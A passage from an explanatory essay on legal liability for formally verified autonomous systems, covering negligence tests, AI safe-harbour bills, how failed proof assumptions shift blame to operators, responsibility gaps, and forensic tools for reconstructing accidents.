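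Loba and colleagues also warn that courts will scrutinise the argument again after an accident, so when and how engineers wrote it matters. Many car companies put it together at the end, from whatever test results they already have. They want engineers to develop it alongside the car and keep revising it once the car is on the road. The company could then show a court dated versions that record what it knew and why it thought the remaining risk acceptable, which would be much more convincing than explaining an assumption for the first time after somebody had died.

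### Could a designer be liable for not verifying?

So far the designer has had a proof. A victim might also argue that a careful designer would have obtained one. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for such arguments in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is owed if its cost, $B$, is less than the expected harm it prevents. If the precaution lowers the probability of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, this means

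$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

Suppose a fault in a delivery robot's software has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of $50 million over the life of the fleet, and verification would cut the chance to 2 per cent. Verification would then reduce the expected loss by $1.5 million, from $2.5 million to $1 million. The designer would be negligent to omit it if it cost $0.5 million, but not if it cost $2 million.

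As verification gets cheaper, a decision to skip it that was reasonable in one year may be careless a few years later, even for the same robot. But the cost of verification also includes writing the specification, checking the model against the machine and repeating the work after updates, and these parts have not become cheaper as fast as the proofs.

Verification should also be compared with the next best precaution rather than with doing nothing. If $0.3 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a loss from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and adding verification would remove only another half a percentage point, that further reduction is worth $0.25 million. A designer who has done the testing therefore does not owe verification, even if it costs only $0.5 million. Victims will have the strongest case where testing works badly, such as when a fault depends on a rare combination of inputs.

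A designer could not defend itself by showing that other companies do not verify their software either. Hand rejected this kind of excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs had lost their barges in a gale on their way up the coast. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard a warning and taken shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a new device, and that the courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Receivers were cheap and worked as their makers claimed. A victim would have to show that the same was true of verification for the kind of software involved, which would be much easier for a small braking controller than for a large neural network.

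The test is less exact than it looks, because nobody knows that a fault has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss, and experts for the two sides would propose very different figures. If verification lowered the probability only to 4.5 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by $0.25 million, and the designer would have no duty to spend $0.5 million on it. Judges rarely ask juries to do the arithmetic, but the comparison shows that a victim would need evidence of how likely the accident was, how much the proof would have reduced that chance, and what the proof would have cost.

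### Safe harbours for verified systems

Marchant's partial shield leaves the decision with the jury. Some legislators want to give designers more certainty through a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The organisation Fathom has promoted one version in several American states. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies that chose to have an independent organisation certify that they meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety would get some protection from liability.

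In these proposals, "verification" means an audit against benchmarks and operating requirements, and a formal proof would be only one way to satisfy the auditor. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) describes a detailed example, Ohio's H.B. 628, introduced in December 2025. Under the bill, the attorney general would license verifiers for particular risks. If a verified AI system injured somebody through one of those risks, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. To overcome the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that the defendant had caused the injury through misconduct listed in the bill. The listed misconduct includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly found risks, and failing to meet a condition on which the verification was expressly based.

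The last item suits formal proofs well. A verifier could turn each assumption within the designer's control into a condition of protection, such as a maximum sensor error, and a designer who broke one would lose that protection. But the list omits specifications that were too weak, which is a large gap because a proof cannot detect that mistake. For example, a licensed verifier might approve a car for the risk of hitting pedestrians when neither the verifier nor the designer had thought of people who cross away from a crossing. If the designer was honest and did everything the verifier asked, a person hit while crossing there would probably lose a claim against the designer.

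Companies can have a financial reason to verify even without the safe harbour that supporters propose as an incentive. In the delivery robot example, a designer that must pay for all the harm its robots do expects to pay $2.5 million without verification and $1 million with it, so it will buy verification at $0.5 million. If verification brought complete immunity, it would save the designer the whole $2.5 million. The designer would then buy it even at $2 million, which is more than the $1.5 million of harm it prevents. An immune designer would also have no financial reason to reduce the risk further, even if another $0.2 million of work would cut the remaining chance of a loss from 2 to 1 per cent and save victims $0.5 million on average.

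A company that could not pay full damages has less reason to verify its robots. If it has only $10 million to lose, verification saves it just $0.3 million, so it will not spend the $0.5 million that verification costs. Compulsory insurance would deal with this better than immunity, because the insurer would charge less for verified robots and victims would still receive compensation.

Under a negligence rule, the case for a safe harbour is a little stronger. A careful designer should not be liable, but it cannot be sure that a jury will recognise its care, and this uncertainty may keep useful products off the market. A presumption of reasonable care reduces the uncertainty. If ordinary evidence is enough to rebut the presumption, the victim can still argue that the designer omitted some other precaution. The Vermont General Assembly's bill *H.792* (2026) would hold an AI developer liable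 for a product's design only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026) combines a new right to sue AI developers with a presumption that a system is not defective if the developer followed certain testing and evaluation procedures. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that the National Cybersecurity Strategy also recommended safe harbours in connection with new liability rules. The pairing makes sense because companies will not work to qualify for a safe harbour if they face little liability outside it.

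A safe harbour can also discourage improvements to a specification. A designer who discovers a better braking rule may keep the old one if changing it means losing protection until the verifier approves the new one. Marchant reports that the car industry has a similar fear about slow federal rules. The Ohio bill would let verifiers update their methods as soon as they notify the attorney general, who would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. The attorney general would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the type it was licensed to prevent, although the verifier might get a chance to put things right. This is too strict for products that can never be perfectly safe. A verifier that approved 100 independent products, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing such a harm, would have an 87 per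 cent chance of seeing at least one, so it would do better to approve only easy cases.

An early version of California's bill SB 813 would have presumed that the developer of a certified AI system had taken reasonable care. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed this presumption, and the summary of the final law does not mention one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law in September, along with another that creates a register of AI auditors. The state has until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of independent verifiers.

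An intermediate version of the bill tried to keep standards both demanding and up to date. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a seven-member commission would have set minimum standards, based on existing law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond that law. It would have reviewed both at least once a year. Nobody would have been liable *solely* for missing a standard. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards in fields from health care to transport. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups. A certified company can still offer its certificate as evidence of care, but it has to persuade the court.

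The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would instead make protection depend on disclosure. PYMNTS reports that it would protect AI developers when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products, but only if the developers publish the system's key design specifications and a model card describing it. The U.S. Senate's text of the bill defines these specifications broadly, including instructions hidden from the user and any "constitution" used in training. Any safe harbour for verified systems should require publication, because it would let outsiders find weaknesses in a specification before somebody got hurt, even though it would not fix them.

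At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model law on catastrophic harm from AI models. It starts from the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which anyone who carries out such an activity is liable regardless of fault, defect or compliance with industry practice. A proof would not be a defence under such a law, but designers would still want one if it made a catastrophe less likely.

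For ordinary injuries, a narrow safe harbour seems better than either extreme. A designer that published its specification, proved that its system met it and kept to the stated conditions could be exempt from punitive damages, unless it knew of a serious danger and did not disclose it. Marchant likewise wants state legislatures to recognise private standards in civil cases, especially for punitive damages. Victims would still get compensation, and the designer would pay for harm that its specification had missed.

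## Would a proof move liability to the operator?

A proof about a car has the form "if these assumptions hold, the car will not hit the vehicle in front". If the car hits it anyway, either an assumption was false or the proof did not describe the car on the road. The manufacturer is responsible for any mismatch between the proof and the car. If an assumption was false, the natural defendant is whoever had a duty to keep it true, and a manufacturer may hope that this will usually be the operator.

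### From a failed assumption to a defendant

Engineers already use this reasoning to find faults. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give each component of a system a *contract* $(a, g)$, in which $a$ is what the component may assume and $g$ is what it guarantees in return. After a failure, they compare each relevant contract with the system's log:

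- If $a$ and $g$ both held, the component did its job.
- If $a$ held and $g$ did not, the component is faulty, or its contract left out something about the conditions it would work in.
- If $a$ did not hold, the contract required nothing of the component, and the search moves to whatever should have made $a$ true.

One example is loosely based on Alice, a driverless car that Caltech entered in a 2007 competition. Alice braked as it approached a junction where other cars were waiting. Braking tilted its laser scanners towards the ground, so they briefly stopped detecting the cars. When Alice stopped, the scanners levelled out and detected the cars again, but the software treated them as new arrivals, so Alice drove into the junction ahead of them.

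How the designer words an assumption can decide who gets the blame. The contract for Alice's perception software guarantees that it detects every waiting car, assuming visibility is not poor. On a clear day the assumption seems to hold, so the fault lies in perception or its contract. But the designer could argue that a tilted scanner is a case of poor visibility. Perception would then not have broken its guarantee, and suspicion would fall on whoever sent Alice out in "poor visibility".

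When the assumption $a$ is false, the contract allows any behaviour, so Graebener and colleagues cannot tell whether the component was also faulty. A false assumption would not excuse a company as completely, because a court can ask whether the designer should have expected the assumption to fail, and can hold two defendants liable for the same accident.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) similarly argues that an operating manual traditionally transfers control of a machine to the operator by setting out what the machine will do in normal use. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The list of assumptions behind a proof works like a very exact manual.

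### One crash with four possible causes

Suppose a German taxi company runs driverless cars. On a motorway, one of its taxis hits the car in front and injures a passenger in that car. The manufacturer had proved that the taxi would not hit the car in front if the road was dry, the taxi had the latest safety update, the car in front braked at no more than 8 m/s², and the sensors measured the gap to within half a metre. In each version of this example, one of these assumptions was false.

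The taxi company is the keeper of the car, so it or its insurer has to compensate the passenger in every version. The failed assumption matters afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover the money. The table covers cases where the new EU product liability rules apply.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company sent the taxi out on an icy road | Taxi company | Taxi company or its insurer |
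| The company skipped a safety update | Taxi company | Taxi company or its insurer |
| The car in front braked at 10 m/s² | Manufacturer, by assuming harder braking | Manufacturer, if the taxi was defective |
| A faulty sensor misjudged the gap | Sensor supplier | Manufacturer, which may recover from the supplier |

The icy road is the clearest case against the operator. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) think that, at the two highest levels of automation, a car's user should be liable only when the car is outside the conditions it was designed for or the user has asked the system to disengage. The insurer could still argue that the taxi was defective if it could measure the temperature but drove onto the ice anyway. A court might agree, because sending a taxi out in bad weather is a foreseeable mistake.

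The missed update also counts against the company, since a manufacturer is not liable for a danger that an update it supplied would have removed. But if the crash would have happened even with the update, the company's failure to install it was not a cause.

When the car in front brakes harder than the designer assumed, the taxi company has done nothing wrong. The taxi kept the proved distance of 69.9 metres when it needed 81.1, and the company had no control over the other car's brakes. The manufacturer chose 8 m/s² as the hardest braking to allow for, so the taxi company's insurer would argue that a taxi that cannot handle a harder emergency stop is less safe than people may expect. If the law had required exactly 8 m/s², the manufacturer could have a defence and the loss would stay with the insurer. In a country that does not make the keeper pay, the injured passenger might get nothing.

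The manufacturer is liable for the faulty sensor because it is a defective part of its car, regardless of what the manufacturer can recover from the supplier. But the sensor's performance also depends on assumptions. If it works only with a clean lens, and the company operating the car ignored an instruction to clean the lens every morning, that company is responsible for the failed assumption.

So the operator bears the loss in the cases of the icy road and the missed update, as it probably would have without the proof. The proof mainly changes the evidence, because a company that received a list with "dry roads only" on it cannot easily claim that it did not know about that limit.

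### Employers and commanders

Suppose a supplier proves that its screening tool selects men and women at similar rates, given a model of people who apply for office jobs. An employer uses it to fill warehouse jobs, where the applicants have different work histories, and it selects far fewer women. The proof's assumption about applicants no longer holds, and the employer was best placed to notice. The employer would have to answer the rejected women's claims with or without the proof, because buying software does not remove its duties under discrimination law. The proof matters more to whether the employer can recover money from the supplier. The employer would struggle to do so if the supplier had clearly limited the proof to office jobs, but would have a better case if the supplier had advertised the tool for every kind of vacancy.

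A proof of individual fairness would still hold for the warehouse jobs, but it would not answer the women's complaint about selection rates.

Suppose reviewers approved an autonomous weapon only for waters without civilian shipping, but a commander uses it in a busy strait and it sinks a fishing boat. The state is responsible for any breach of the law of war. The commander knew the conditions of approval and could face military discipline for ignoring them. A war crime conviction is much less likely, because the written conditions show that he took a risk, not that he meant to kill civilians. Command responsibility would not apply either, since it requires a crime by a subordinate.

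### Assumptions that no operator can meet

An obvious way for designers to abuse this scheme is to assume too much of the operator. If a proof assumes that a safety driver will always take over in time to prevent a crash, it is trivial to prove that the car never crashes, however bad its software is. In logic, $a \Rightarrow g$ is true whenever $a$ is false, so an assumption that nobody can satisfy makes every guarantee provable. A verifier can check that the assumptions do not contradict each other, but not that a tired driver can meet them.

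*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people end up in this position even when nobody plans it. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room did not display the water level directly, and the operators wrongly concluded from another reading that there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A journalist later argued that the plant would have recovered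 on its own if the operators had left the pumps alone. The safety system did depend on the pumps staying on, but the control room's designers had not given the operators the information they needed. The plant's managers had also cut back on valve testing to save time and money.

Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to an account that considers only those mistakes. Her description fits the fatal Uber crash of 2018 well, since the safety driver was prosecuted and the company faced no charges. The driver had, however, been looking away from the road.

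The law limits how much liability a designer can shift to the operator by writing harsh assumptions about them into the proof. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer does not escape liability merely because a driver's lapse went against the instructions, and the jury in the Autopilot case did not excuse the manufacturer on that ground either. In Britain, the user in charge loses immunity from prosecution once the time allowed for taking over has run out, so a regulator should refuse to authorise a car that allows only half a second to take over.

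These rules give less protection to a business that operates the system. A manufacturer can sell its taxis under a contract in which the taxi company promises to keep every assumption in the proof true and to reimburse the manufacturer if it fails to do so. Courts are generally less willing to protect a company from a bad bargain than to protect a consumer. Safe harbours could leave operators more exposed to liability if they protected designers whenever an operator broke a condition.

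A fairer rule would count a failed assumption against an operator only if the operator knew about the assumption and could realistically have kept it true. If the machine can check the assumption itself, the designer should make it do so. A driverless taxi can check its software version and the outside temperature before it leaves the depot, and stay there if either doesn't match what the proof assumes.

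### The responsibility gap

So far, somebody has been able to keep each assumption true or choose a safer one. Matthias argues that with learning machines there may be nobody to hold responsible, which he calls a *responsibility gap*. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. A machine that changes its own rules while in use weakens both the manufacturer's and the operator's control, since neither can predict what it will do. He imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on.

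In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible, and argued that blaming either human for the machine's choice would be unfair and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Because he thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

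Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the law. It cites the limits of command responsibility and the immunity of military contractors. It adds that a commander might be unable to stop an unlawful attack if communications failed or the weapon acted too fast, and that programmers and manufacturers might not foresee such an attack. Human Rights Watch also argues that no-fault compensation for victims would not be enough, because it neither punishes anyone nor shows that justice has been done. The organisation campaigns for a ban on these weapons, but the legal obstacles it lists are real.

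It helps to separate the lack of anyone to blame from the lack of anyone to pay. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, distinguish three gaps:

- The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states.
- The *responsibility gap* arises when nobody had enough control over the system to deserve moral blame.
- The *liability gap* arises when the injured person has to bear the loss because nobody else is liable for it.

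In the German taxi crash, the keeper pays even if the car in front braked harder than anyone could reasonably have expected. There is therefore no liability gap, though there may still be a responsibility gap.

Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A proof can reduce the uncertainty about the system, but it starts from the specification and so cannot close the semantic gap. Their paper describes perception software that gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although a person could not tell the frames apart. As in the Uber crash, a proof about braking would not fix that problem.

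### Can a proof close it?

A proof can restore some of the control that Matthias thinks is missing. In another of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias accepts that somebody might prove that the lift's algorithm will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time. That proof would not help the executive. But the manufacturer could prove that nobody ever waits more than five minutes, perhaps by adding a simple monitor that overrides the learning software. It still could not predict the lift's movements, but it would know that this failure could not happen as long as the proof's assumptions held. A verified speed limit near people would give the same kind of assurance about the robot dog, whatever gait it learned.

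A manufacturer can fairly be blamed if it could have provided such a guarantee at reasonable cost and did not. Proofs therefore narrow the gap for harms that somebody thought to specify.

Written assumptions may also make it easier to hold programmers criminally liable. Bo (2022), in *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?*, asks when programmers have enough control over a car or weapon to be guilty of a crime committed with it. Her basic test is whether the programmer could foresee the risk that led to the harm, and whether dealing with that risk was part of the programmer's job. For example, if a crash happens because an outside firm mislabelled the training images, the programmer arguably could not have foreseen it. But a prosecutor could use a written assumption about other cars' braking to show foresight, much as a victim's lawyer could in a civil case. The prosecutor would also have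 to prove causation and at least serious carelessness, and the carelessness would be hard to prove if a regulator had approved the assumption.

Some philosophers deny that learning machines create a special responsibility gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016 that the crucial question about a weapon is whether it distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility takes several forms, so people may still have to answer for a technology when blame in the fullest sense would be inappropriate.

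For verified systems, the sceptics seem mostly right, because a person chose each assumption and can be asked to defend it. Some accidents will still happen when everybody has chosen reasonably, but this is also true of older machines. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and notes that society bears the loss. Compulsory insurance can deal with such cases on the roads, but the objection of Human Rights Watch is stronger in war, since insurance would not punish anyone.

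A proof can also hide a gap in responsibility. If the proof assumes that the safety driver will perform a task no human can perform, the driver will appear to be at fault in the records after every crash. Investigators may then stop looking at the design, even though the driver had no real control and nobody deserves the blame.

### Questioning the software after an accident

To apply any of this, investigators have to find out which assumption failed. Graebener and colleagues work backwards through the contracts. In one of their examples, two components each send a number to a third. The system guarantees a final output of at most 2, but the logged output is 3. The third component broke its guarantee, but that guarantee depended on neither input exceeding 5, and one was 7. The component that sent the 7 had guaranteed at most 3, and its own assumptions held, so it is the faulty one. The method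 found the fault by checking six of the ten conditions. It works only if the log contains the relevant values, and it misses faults that cancel each other out.

An investigator may also need to know what the software would have done in other circumstances. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for this called soid. It translates the program's code and its log of the accident into logic, then uses an automatic solver to answer three kinds of question: whether the car *did* something, whether it *might* have done it under changed conditions, and whether it *would* have done it under all of those conditions.

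Researchers tested soid on a simulated crash at a junction. A self-driving car without the right of way moved off after detecting that another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on, and the two collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car: a normal one, an impatient one rewarded only for speed, and a "pathological" one rewarded heavily for crashing. All three made the same move, so no one could tell from the crash alone which version was driving.

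The tool showed that a different turn signal might have kept the normal car where it was, but the impatient and pathological cars would have moved off whatever the signal. Changing the other car's position might have made the pathological car wait, but never the impatient one. The tool took about 8 seconds to answer each question about the signal, and between two and five minutes for each question about a range of positions.

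A court could use such answers to judge how serious the wrong was. A manufacturer whose car made an understandable mistake about a turn signal deserves different treatment from one whose car ignored other traffic. In the taxi example, an investigator could run the same scene through the old and updated software to see whether the missed update mattered. The investigator could also replace the faulty sensor reading with the true distance and check whether the taxi would have braked in time.

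Because soid examines the whole program, it can also catch errors that a proof about one component would miss. In a medical example from Judson and colleagues, a decision tree correctly estimates health risk from body mass index, but the surrounding program expects kilograms and metres and receives pounds and inches. For a patient who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, the program would calculate an index of 0.05 instead of about 36. A proof about the decision tree would still hold. The designer might blame the clinic for entering the wrong units, but the program could easily have rejected a height of 70 metres.

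The tool does not yet handle deep neural networks, which limits its use for real cars. It also assumes that the code and logs are the ones from the accident, and it calculates what the software would have decided but not how other drivers would have reacted. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test that addresses the physical crash more directly. It replays the other car's path exactly and checks whether any permitted way of controlling the self-driving car would have avoided the collision. In practice, the test tries only one reference controller, so it can show that a crash was avoidable but not that it was unavoidable.

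Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened but for a person's action. Tests of this kind can point to too many people. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) applies the but-for test to a head-on crash between an overtaking car and an oncoming car that accelerates, and finds that both drivers' actions were necessary. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a man who braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. He could probably have prevented the crash by driving on, but he was trying to obey the law.

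The but-for test can also point to too few. If two robots each receive a command that would have injured a worker by itself, removing either command changes nothing, so the test clears both. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, deal with this by looking for the smallest set of commands $X$ whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding a set of other facts $W$ fixed. Each command in the set then gets a degree of responsibility of

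$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

Here the set contains both commands and no other facts need to be held fixed, so each command has a degree of one half. These degrees measure involvement, not shares of the compensation.

Du and Chen report separately whether each person or machine had a duty, broke it, and caused harm by doing so. They also require everyone to sign their messages digitally, so that nobody can rewrite the log undetected. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, their system assigned no blame, while language models used as judges always assigned it to someone, even when "none" was an option. The researchers designed these accidents themselves, so real ones will be harder to judge.

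The system needs a list of duties before it can find anyone at fault. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. If the manufacturer writes the list and requires the safety driver to take over within half a second, the system will correctly report that a driver who takes longer broke a duty. Regulators should therefore approve the list before the car goes on the road, and operators and safety drivers should be free to object to duties they cannot perform.
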